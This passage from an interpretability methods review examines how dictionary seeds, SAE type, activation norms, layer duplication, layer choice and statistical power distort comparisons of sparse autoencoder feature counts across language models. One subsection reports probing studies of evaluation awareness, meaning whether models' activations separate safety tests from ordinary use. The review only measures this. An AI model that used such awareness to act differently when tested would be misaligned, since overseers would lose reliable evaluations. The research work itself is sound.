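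| Llama-3.1-8B | 16,384 | 9,795 → 11,996 | 66% → 68% | 40% → 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 5,098 → 7,638 | 48% → 61% | 6% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9,216 | 7,501 → 8,047 | 58% → 62% | 87% → 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 9,603 → 10,264 | 58% → 61% | 92% → 95% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, tested with two seeds, the bypass raised the shared portion of the top 50 latents from 38% to 84%. It changed little in the Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant. Across whole dictionaries, the bypass made a large difference only in Qwen, so massive activations don't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Massive activations matter most for studies that select a fixed number of latents by importance.

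The number of live latents affects raw counts more directly. The Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B dictionaries have the same width, but Gemma's has 88% more live latents to test without the bypass and 34% more with it.

In the Pythia rows, sharing also rises with model size, from 47% to 62%, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Delisle and Tan used much narrower dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did, and 5 million tokens of text instead of 8 billion. They also left out latents that rarely fire, which are the least likely to recur. It is unclear which of these differences reverses the trend, so we can't predict whether a larger model's dictionary will be more reproducible or less.

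### SAE type, sparsity and training text

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency between runs is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. They propose a score that averages similarity over all pairs, without a threshold. For two dictionaries of *M* latents with decoder directions *a* and *a*′, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\lvert a_i \cdot a'_{\sigma(i)} \rvert}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert a'_{\sigma(i)} \rVert}$$

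where σ gives each latent in the first dictionary a different partner in the second. Identical dictionaries score 1. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.3, the score would be 0.69.

The table compares their scores with the percentage of live latents that Delisle and Tan found to be shared in the same two models. "Standard" SAEs use the activity penalty described earlier. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

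| SAE type | Score, Pythia-160M | Score, Gemma-2-2B | Shared, Pythia-160M | Shared, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 49% | 58% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 45% | 60% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | 46% | 57% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 45% | 61% |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 78% | 71% |

Standard SAEs have the lowest scores but the highest percentages. Paulo and Belrose also found standard SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs. Rare latents probably explain part of this conflict. Song and colleagues included every latent, and their standard SAEs had many that almost never fired, which lowered the average. They also chose the settings that gave each SAE type its highest score. The JumpReLU scores show that using the same SAE type for two models doesn't guarantee equal reproducibility.

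The best sparsity level may also differ between models. TopK SAEs scored highest with 20 active latents per token in Pythia-160M and 80 in Gemma-2-2B, although the Gemma dictionaries were also four times as wide. In artificial data with 8 features active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the features best when they used 8 latents. Recovery was worse with more or fewer latents, and it worsened more sharply with fewer. Using the same L0 for both models could therefore put one at a disadvantage.

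There is less direct evidence on training text, but Song and colleagues' artificial data suggest it could have a large effect. When the dictionary was too small to cover every feature, the number of latents assigned to a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4. At that rate, a subject twice as common in the training text would get about 2.6 times as many latents. In Pythia-160M, more common latents were also more reproducible. The average similarity between runs was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. Counts for rare subjects therefore probably depend on less reproducible latents.

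### Activation cut-offs and evaluation text

Many counts include only latents that are active on some sample of text, so the researcher has to set a threshold for "active". The same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another. If one model's activations are ten times as large as a second model's, and the decoder directions have the same length, the first model's latents must fire about ten times as strongly to reconstruct them. A threshold of 1 might then exclude weak activations in the second model but almost none in the first.

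van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had to adjust their sampling for a similar reason. They wanted about 250 active latents from each of two models. For Pythia-160M they sampled 300 candidates, but for Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, they sampled 2,000 because its latents fired less often.

The evaluation text also changed which latents qualified. For Pythia, 258 latents had at least one activating example in the Pile, the SAE's training data, and 215 had one in Wikipedia. Some latents may represent things that Wikipedia rarely mentions. Requiring ten activating examples instead of one also cut the number of qualifying latents in Apertus-8B by 51%.

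Counts of interpretable features can also vary with the choice of examples used in scoring. Researchers usually have one language model describe a latent from examples and another test the description. In one version of this test on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, while SAE type accounted for less than 7%. Whether a latent near the pass mark is counted could easily depend on which examples were chosen.

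### Latents that respond to the size of an activation

In a standard SAE, a latent's activation depends on the direction of the model's activation vector and on its length, or norm. For an encoder direction *w* and an activation *x*, ignoring offsets, the score is

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(w, x)$$

If *w* has length 1, a token with a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 8, while a token with a norm of 50 and a cosine of 0.2 scores 10. When only a limited number of activations are kept, high-norm tokens can therefore activate latents that match them poorly.

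Most modern language models rescale activations before each layer uses them, which removes most of the information in the norm. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) tests an SAE whose score also depends little on the norm. The SAE replaces the usual score with one based on ‖*x*‖<sup>*a*</sup> cos(*w*, *x*), where *a* = 1 gives the standard score and *a* = 0 removes the norm entirely. The value of *a* is learned during training, and it settled at about 0.26 in Qwen3-8B.

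They then compared this dictionary with a standard one that reconstructed activations equally well. Of the 64,450 live latents in the standard dictionary, 55,789 had no counterpart in the new one. The quarter of tokens with the largest norms accounted for 86% of these unmatched latents' activations. If an association test compared two sets of text and one had more of these high-norm tokens, thousands of the unmatched latents could pass the test for that reason alone.

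Some of these latents may still be meaningful. A language model judged about 20% of the latents in each dictionary to be interpretable, and high-norm tokens may have other properties in common. But the new dictionary isolated known concepts better. Its best single latent classified text correctly 81% of the time, compared with 67% for the best one in the standard dictionary.

This advantage varied by model. In a separate test with less training, it averaged 5.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 11.7 in Qwen3-4B and 9.2 in Qwen3-8B, and changed little with dictionary size. It disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use an older form of rescaling. A standard SAE may therefore distort the counts of two models by different amounts, even with identical settings.

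### Using several dictionaries per model

To judge a difference in feature counts between two models, researchers need to know how much the count varies between dictionaries for the same model. Naihin and Stambler measured this kind of variation for classification accuracy. They trained three SAEs of each kind and found standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points, far smaller than the 14.6-point difference between the two kinds.

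The same approach works for counts. Suppose a researcher trains three dictionaries for a small model and three for a large one, changing only the seed, and tests all six on the same texts. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| | Small model | Large model | Difference in means | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable counts | 140, 150, 160 | 190, 200, 210 | 50 | 27 to 73 |
| Variable counts | 110, 150, 190 | 160, 200, 240 | 50 | −41 to 141 |

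The intervals come from the standard error of the difference,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\mathrm{small}}^2}{3} + \frac{s_{\mathrm{large}}^2}{3}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of a model's three counts. It is 10 for both models in the first outcome and 40 in the second, which gives standard errors of 8.2 and 32.7. With only three dictionaries per model, the interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the difference.

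The average difference is 50 in both outcomes, but only the first gives good evidence that the large model has more significant latents under these settings. In the second, a researcher with one dictionary per model could have found anywhere from 30 fewer to 130 more significant latents in the large model. Testing more texts would not remove this variation between dictionaries.

This check isn't always possible with public collections. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so researchers can't use the collection to measure how much a count varies between seeds. Training with more seeds also doesn't correct for a sparsity level or SAE type that suits one model better in every run. To check for that, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison with other settings.

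## How do the number of layers and the choice of layer change the count?

A pooled count adds up the significant latents from several layers, so it tends to be higher for a model with more layers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2. These cover all 26 layers of the model with 2 billion parameters (2B) and all 42 layers of the one with 9 billion (9B). With 16,384 latents per layer, the numbers available for testing are

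$$26 \times 16{,}384 = 425{,}984 \;\;\text{(2B)}, \qquad 42 \times 16{,}384 = 688{,}128 \;\;\text{(9B)}$$

If 1% of latents pass at every layer of both models, the pooled counts are about 4,260 and 6,880. The larger model has 1.62 times as many significant latents only because it has 1.62 times as many layers. (Testing more latents also makes a corrected significance threshold stricter, which would reduce the gap somewhat.)

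The gap grows if the researcher uses the widest dictionaries that cover every layer. These have 65,536 latents per layer in the 2B model and 131,072 in the 9B model. The totals are 1.7 million and 5.5 million, so the 9B model has 3.2 times as many. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents altogether, and Lieberum and colleagues note that many of them probably overlap.

### Counting the same feature at several layers

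Some of this overlap occurs because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 4 unless something removes it. Researchers usually train a separate SAE at each layer, and each one may learn its own latent for that direction. A count pooled across layers then includes the feature once for each SAE that learned it.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how many latents repeat from one layer to the next in GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents at each of its 12 layers (*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*). They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated the activations of every latent with those of every latent in the next layer. If a latent's highest correlation was at least 0.95, they classed it as "passed through". These duplicates made up to nearly half of the dictionary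 in the early layers and about 20% in the later layers.

In one chain of duplicates, layers 0 to 5 each have a latent for panic, and each of these correlates at 0.96 to 0.99 with a latent in the next layer. A count of fear-related latents pooled across layers would include this one feature at least six times.

The amount of duplication depends on the threshold. An experimenter chose 0.95 by looking at pairs of latents with similar correlations, judging from short machine-written descriptions whether they meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold to match. Some of the descriptions were wrong. For example, one latent described as being about padding and cushioning fires on the words "pad" and "pads". A lower threshold would find more duplicates, and *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites Balagansky and colleagues (2024), who found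 that most residual-stream features change relatively little between layers.

A feature may also persist even if its latent has no match in the next layer. Balcells and colleagues looked for the latent's direction in the reconstruction error of the next layer's SAE, to check whether that SAE had missed the feature. They found no sign of it there and suggest that such features may split or merge, in which case the next layer could still hold the information in a different set of latents.

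The amount of duplication also seems to depend on model size. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. In larger models, activations at adjacent layers were more similar, and latents fired at more layers. Most of the models were Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

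An invented example shows how this could affect a comparison. Suppose that every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B has 100 significant latents. In the 2B model, 40% of those at each layer duplicate one from the layer before, and in the 9B model 60% do. If a chain of duplicates counts only once, the number of distinct features is

$$D = N_1 + \sum_{\ell=2}^{L} (1 - q_\ell)\, N_\ell$$

where *N*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the number of significant latents at layer ℓ and *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share that duplicate one from the previous layer.

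| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | 2,600 | 4,200 | 1.62 |
| Distinct features | 1,600 | 1,740 | 1.09 |

Most of the larger model's apparent advantage disappears once the duplicates are gone.

### Comparing single layers

Using one layer from each model avoids these problems, but the researcher has to decide which layers correspond. One option is to match absolute depth, but the 13th layer is halfway through Gemma 2 2B and less than a third of the way through Gemma 2 9B. The alternative is to match relative depth, *d* = ℓ/*L*, where ℓ is the layer's position counted from 1 and *L* is the number of layers. At a relative depth of 0.5, the 13th layer of the 2B model corresponds to the 21st layer of the 9B model.

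Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, provide the best general evidence for relative depth. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text at each layer, they found the 10 other texts with the most similar activations. They then scored a pair of layers by the average share of these neighbours that the layers had in common:

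$$S(f, g) = \frac{1}{10 \times 2048} \sum_{x} \left| U_f(x) \cap U_g(x) \right|$$

Here *U*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) is the set of 10 neighbours of text *x* at layer *f*. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths tended to score higher than layers at different depths. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none.

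The correspondence is approximate. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the two layers that agreed on 7 neighbours are at relative depths of about 0.31 and 0.48. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of representations as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model. Their score also reflects the overall arrangement of texts, so a particular subject could still be most visible at different depths in two models.

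Latents also differ in kind between early and late layers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each latent, they used the logit lens, which converts a direction inside the model into a list of the output tokens it favours. They then computed two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list.
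- The output score measures how much the probability of the listed tokens rises when the researcher amplifies the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt ("In my experience,").

In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. For example, a latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it barely raises the probability of that word. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it makes the model write about hair. In the layers between, both scores were low.

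Latents at the same absolute layer can therefore differ in kind between models. Gemma Scope numbers layers from 0, so its layer 20 is the 21st. Its relative depth is 0.81 in the 2B model, where most latents relate to what the model is about to write, and 0.5 in the 9B model, where they relate more to what the model has read or have low scores on both measures. A test for association with words in the prompt could find more significant latents in the 9B model for this reason alone.

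### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Research on evaluation awareness shows that choosing layers by relative depth can also fail. Evaluation awareness here means how well a model's activations distinguish evaluations, such as safety tests, from ordinary use. The studies measure it with linear probes, which project activations onto a single direction, rather than by counting latents, but they also have to choose which layer to measure.

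In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the difference in activation between the evaluation and ordinary versions of 203 pairs of prompts, and used the result as the probe's direction. They tested each probe on 400 other prompts and scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance. They kept the best layer for each model and recorded its relative depth. Evaluation awareness appeared to increase with model size as a power law, and the best layers were mostly early to middle ones.

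Two features of the study weaken this conclusion. Most of the trend comes from comparing different families, because the main analysis included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two of every other family. Chaudhary and colleagues also excluded the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, citing evidence that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. Even among the models they kept, Gemma-3-27B was an outlier, with its best score at layer 3.

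In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family and included Qwen. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation.

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
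| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

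In Qwen 2.5, the score rises, falls and then partly recovers as models get larger. With 400 prompts, a score near 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.024, so the fall from 0.792 to 0.690 is probably real, but the difference between the two largest models could be due to chance. In Gemma 2, larger models have lower scores and are also less accurate when asked directly, so the probe is less likely to be the cause of the decline.

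Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, none of them reproduced much of the rest, and Qwen did no better than the other families. This counts against simple memorisation as a reason to exclude Qwen, though the models may still have been trained on a lot of text about AI evaluations. Manek's results show that the power law isn't a general rule, but they don't show that it is wrong for the models that Chaudhary and colleagues kept, because the two papers used different versions of Gemma and Llama.

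The most important result for feature counts is that the depth of the best layer can change with model size. In both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer is near the end in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. The two Llama models are close in size, and the best layer is near the middle in both.

Suppose that counts of significant latents followed the same pattern, with 100 at each model's best layer and 40 at layers far from it. In Gemma 2 2B, the best layer is the 23rd of 26, and in the 27B model it is the 14th of 46. The result would then depend on the layer the researcher picked:

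| Layers compared | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 23rd layer of both | 100 | 40 |
| 14th layer of both | 40 | 100 |
| Relative depth 0.89 in both | 100 | 40 |
| Relative depth 0.30 in both | 40 | 100 |

Comparing two models at the same absolute or relative depth can make either one appear to have more significant features, even if their peak counts are equal. Nobody has shown that this happens with counts of latents for evaluation awareness. A probe measures how easily one direction separates the prompts, and the layer where this is easiest could differ from the layer with the largest number of significant latents.

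### Which layers have public dictionaries?

Training dictionaries for every layer takes a lot of compute, so many researchers depend on public collections. This table lists Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries, with layers numbered from 0 and widths rounded.

| Model | Layers | Widths at every layer | Other widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,000 and 65,000 | 32,000, 131,000, 262,000 and 524,000 at layer 12; 1 million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
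| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16,000 and 131,000 | 32,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 524,000 at layer 20; 1 million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | none | 131,000 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |

The selected layers are at relative depths of about 0.24, 0.5 and 0.76 in all three models. The 2B and 9B models can be compared at equal width at every layer, but only with the 16,000-latent dictionaries. The 9B and 27B models can be compared at three depths. All three models can be compared at equal width only at the middle layer.

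A pooled count can be especially misleading when only some of a model's layers are covered. The 27B model's three covered layers have 393,216 latents in total, fewer than the 425,984 in the narrowest complete set for the 2B model and about 7% of the 5.5 million in the widest complete set for the 9B model. A researcher who pooled all the available latents could find that the largest model has the fewest significant ones.

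The three shared depths can also miss the layers that matter. In Manek's results for Gemma 2, the best layers are at relative depths of 0.89 and 0.98 in the two smaller models and 0.30 in the 27B model. One of the 27B model's dictionaries is for a layer slightly before its best one, but the deepest shared depth is well short of the best layers in the smaller models.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the newer collection for Gemma 3, has much more even coverage than the first Gemma Scope. It provides dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also provides widths up to 1 million at four layers per model, at relative depths of about 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85. For one combination of width and sparsity at those four layers, it includes dictionaries trained from several random seeds, so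 researchers can check how much results vary between seeds, which the first Gemma Scope does not allow.

Pooling the four selected layers gives all five models the same number of latents at each width. Pooling every layer gives the largest model more latents than the smallest, because it has more than three times as many layers. However, the four layers would miss a peak as early as those in the two largest Qwen models, so the complete set is worth checking first.

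### Ways to handle depth

If every layer has a dictionary, researchers can report a full layer profile, which plots the number of significant latents at each layer against relative depth. A feature that persists through ten layers is counted once at each, so the average count per layer doesn't automatically increase with the number of layers. In the opening example, the average is 164 latents per layer for both models. Averages can hide a shift in depth, so researchers should report the curve as well. If the larger model's curve is higher at nearly every depth, the choice of layer can't explain the difference.

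Researchers can also compare each model at its own best layer. This allows for a peak that shifts between models, but picking the highest of many counts favours layers that are high by chance. Suppose every layer in both Gemma models has 100 significant latents on average, with counts varying independently with a standard deviation of 10. The highest count would typically be about 120 among 26 layers and 122 among 42. The extra layers make little difference here, but both counts are about 20% too high. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer using half of the texts and counting significant latents on the other half. This doesn't correct for a dictionary that happened to split a feature into many latents during training, because the same latents would pass on both halves.

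A pooled count can still estimate how many different features appear anywhere in a model, but only if duplicates are merged. Lieberum and colleagues listed matching features across layers as an open problem. McDougall and colleagues, who listed it again a year later, developed a partial solution when they needed starting points for SAEs that span several layers. They selected latents one layer at a time, starting from the earliest, and for each selected latent they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by comparing the earlier latent's decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction.

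Using this method to count features would require a minimum similarity, because the most similar latent in a later layer may still represent something else. It is also unclear how to count features that become more specific in later layers. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found a latent at layer 2 that fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 that fires mainly on evidence in court. Merging them would treat a general feature and a specific one as the same, while keeping both would count some of the same information twice.

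Another option is to remove carried-forward information before training the SAE. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear map with an offset from one selected layer to a later one, which separates what the later layer carries forward from what is new. An SAE trained on the new part should produce fewer duplicates. However, the map also removes any new feature that the later layer forms as a linear combination of earlier ones, so the count would leave that feature out.

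Researchers can train one dictionary for all layers, either with a single SAE, as Lawson and colleagues did, or with a crosscoder. The number of available latents then doesn't depend on the number of layers. But Lawson and colleagues found that on a single token, a latent often fires at only one layer, though they had expected it to stay active at later ones. Different latents may therefore represent the same feature at different layers, and the count would still include some duplicates. The SAEs they trained also left about 10% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, so a shared dictionary may miss more in some models than in others.

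## How does statistical power decide how many features pass?

Even with the dictionary and the layers fixed, the count depends on how much text the researcher runs through the model. If the sample is too small, a latent that responds differently to two kinds of text can fail the test. A latent with no real difference can also pass by chance. How often each error happens depends on the number of texts, the number of latents and the significance threshold. Two models whose latents behave identically can therefore have very different counts.

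### Effect size and power

With a *p*-value threshold of 0.05, a latent with no real difference passes 5% of the time. The *p*-value falls as either the difference or the number of texts grows, so it is a poor measure of how large the difference is. Cohen's *d*, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, measures only the size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If activations were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.5 would mean that a random text of one kind activates the latent more strongly than a random text of the other kind 64% of the time.

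Statistical power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. With *n* texts of each kind and a two-sided threshold α, it is approximately

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(d\,\sqrt{n/2} \;-\; z_{\alpha/2}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. For a threshold of α = 0.05, *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96.

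A latent with a *d* of 0.5 passes 71% of the time with 50 texts of each kind, and almost always with 200. But a latent with a *d* of 0.2 passes only 52% of the time with 200 texts of each kind, and 81% with 400. If many of a model's latents have small effects, the count will keep rising as the researcher adds texts.

### Correcting for hundreds of thousands of tests

The dictionaries with 16,384 latents per layer offer 425,984 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 688,128 for Gemma 2 9B. Suppose that none of them responds differently to the two kinds of text, and that the researcher tests them all at 0.05 with no correction. The expected numbers of passes are

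$$0.05 \times 425{,}984 \approx 21{,}300, \qquad 0.05 \times 688{,}128 \approx 34{,}400$$

The larger model appears to have 13,100 more features even though neither has any. Adding more text would not remove this difference, because the false positive rate is 5% at any sample size.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. A latent passes if

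$$p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}$$

This correction keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below α. For 425,984 tests and an α of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.00000012, and *z*<sub>α/2</sub> rises from 1.96 to 5.30. The correction removes almost all false positives, but many real differences no longer pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives and limits their share instead. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass, at a level *q*. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds

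$$k = \max\left\{\, i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q \,\right\}$$

The *k* latents with the smallest *p*-values then pass. For example, if five latents have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, and *q* is 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third *p*-value is the last one within its limit, so three latents pass. Only one would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

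Either correction can shrink a count considerably. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) reports 60 tests for links between types of prompt edit and performance. Eleven passed at 0.05 without correction, and two passed under Benjamini–Hochberg.

To see how the corrections affect a comparison, suppose that exactly 1,000 latents differ between the two kinds of text, each with a *d* of 0.5. They are among 425,984 latents in one case and 5,505,024 in the other, which is the total for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents at each of its 42 layers. The table shows how many of the 1,000 pass, calculated with the normal approximation and with α and *q* both set to 0.05.

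| Texts per condition | Latents tested | Real differences found, Bonferroni | Real differences found, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 425,984 | 380 | 870 |
| 200 | 5,505,024 | 230 | 690 |
| 400 | 425,984 | 960 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 5,505,024 | 910 | 1,000 |

With 200 texts and a Bonferroni correction, the count is 40% lower for the larger set, although both sets contain the same 1,000 differences. With 400 texts, it is about 6% lower. Testing more latents therefore tends to raise an uncorrected count but can lower a corrected one.

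Benjamini–Hochberg finds more of the differences than Bonferroni because its p-value threshold rises with the number of latents that pass. If *k* latents pass, the threshold is *k* times Bonferroni's. With 200 texts, about 46 false positives also pass in the smaller set and 36 in the larger, which brings the total counts to about 920 and 730.

The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold therefore depends on the share of latents with real differences. If the larger set contained about 12,900 real differences, the same share as in the smaller set, Benjamini–Hochberg would find 87% of the real differences in each set. Bonferroni would still find 38% in the smaller set and 23% in the larger one.

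A disadvantage is that one group of latents can affect whether others pass. Suppose the two sets of text also happen to differ in formatting, and 10,000 of the 425,984 latents respond strongly to that difference. These would all pass and make the threshold more lenient, so about 960 of the original 1,000 latents would pass instead of 870. A confound in one model's texts could therefore raise the count even among latents unrelated to it.

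The figures in the table are approximate. An exact *t*-test would give about 350 and 200 for the first two Bonferroni entries. Latents are also inactive on most texts, so their activations are far from normally distributed, and the approximation is least reliable for very small *p*-values. Repeating the test many times with shuffled labels avoids assuming normality, but the smallest possible *p*-value is then about one divided by the number of shuffles. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 425,984 tests would therefore take more than 8 million shuffles.

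### Splitting with small and large samples

Feature splitting can raise or lower the count, depending on the sample size. For example, a latent might fire on 10% of ordinary texts and 20% of texts about a particular subject. If a wider dictionary replaces it with four latents that divide those texts equally, each fires on 2.5% of ordinary texts and 5% of texts about the subject. The table gives the *p*-values when the shares in the sample match these percentages exactly.

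| | *p* with 200 texts per condition | *p* with 2,000 texts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original latent | 0.005 | below 10<sup>−17</sup> |
| Each of the four | 0.19 | 0.00003 |

At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, feature splitting in the same model changes the number of significant features from 1 to 0 with 200 texts and from 1 to 4 with 2,000.

The difference arises because splitting reduces the effect size, *d*, from 0.28 to 0.13 for each narrow latent. The number of texts needed for 80% power therefore rises from about 200 per condition to about 900.

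Real samples vary by chance, so the result for 200 texts is less clear-cut. The original latent would pass in about 80% of such samples and each of the four narrow ones in about 26%, so on average about one of the four would pass. A stricter threshold makes the loss larger. With a Bonferroni correction for 425,984 tests and 2,000 texts per condition, the original latent would still pass, but each narrow one would pass only about 13% of the time. If the samples matched the percentages above exactly, all four narrow latents would need more than 3,200 texts per condition to pass.

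If a larger model's dictionary splits features more finely, its count of significant features can be too low relative to the smaller model's when the sample is small and too high when the sample is large.

### Why the same texts can give different power

Using the same texts for both models doesn't guarantee equal power. In the study of task failure in GPT-2 small, the model itself determined the size of the two groups, because it failed on 61 prompts and succeeded on 239. For groups of unequal size, the term *d*√(*n*/2) in the power formula becomes

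$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}}$$

Suppose a larger model fails on only 15 of the same 300 prompts, and its dictionary also has 24,576 latents. With a Bonferroni correction at 0.05, a latent with a *d* of 1 would pass 99% of the time in GPT-2 but only 16% of the time in the larger model. The larger model would appear to have fewer failure features because it fails less often.

Models can also need different amounts of text when the groups are equal. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, estimated directions for concepts such as deception and urgency from about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. In each pair, one sentence expressed the concept and a similar one did not. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the sentences that expressed the concept and those that did not. To test reliability, Henry split the pairs in half, estimated the direction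 from each half, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two estimates.

The similarity was between 0.966 and 0.975 in seven models, but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B. The likely reason is that Gemma-2-2B spreads the difference between the sentences over many more dimensions, which makes the average harder to estimate. Size doesn't explain the lower similarity, because several of the seven models have roughly as many parameters. A lack of information doesn't explain it either, because a classifier trained on half of Gemma's pairs could identify the concept in the other half.

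Henry fitted the similarity as a function of the number of pairs:

$$\cos(n) = \frac{1}{1 + c/n}$$

The constant *c* was about 49 for Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 for GPT-2, so Gemma would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for the same reliability. A similarity of 0.95 requires 19*c* pairs, or about 930 for Gemma and 63 for GPT-2. The slowest concepts in Gemma, including deception, would need between 1,272 and 1,486 pairs. These numbers are extrapolations, and a separate pilot put Gemma's *c* at about 81.

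The test measured average directions rather than SAE latents, so we can't infer from it how much power a latent count would have. But if Gemma's latents also divide the difference into many small parts, each one will have a lower *d*. The result matters because many studies use Gemma-2-2B for its public dictionaries. Henry did not test Gemma-2-9B, the most natural model to compare with it.

In the same paper, more data reversed a conclusion about a single model. Henry compared a new method of choosing the layer at which to read a concept with another method. In OPT-6.7B, the new method did better for 7 of 17 concepts in an initial, smaller sample, and for 13 of 17 with 250 pairs.

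In genetics, counts of significant results have long risen with sample size. Studies of height, for example, test a very large number of genetic variants for an association with height and report how many pass a threshold. *Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide Scans for Human Adult Stature Identifies Novel Loci* reports results at the same threshold for its full sample and for a subset. In the subset of 9,400 people, 20 regions of the genome passed, compared with 35 in the full sample of 12,611, which was about a third larger.

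The increase continued in later studies. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the first three genome-wide studies of height, with more than 50,000 samples in total, found 54 associated locations, and that a study of more than 180,000 people found 180. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that a study of 5.4 million people, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), found 12,111 independent variants.

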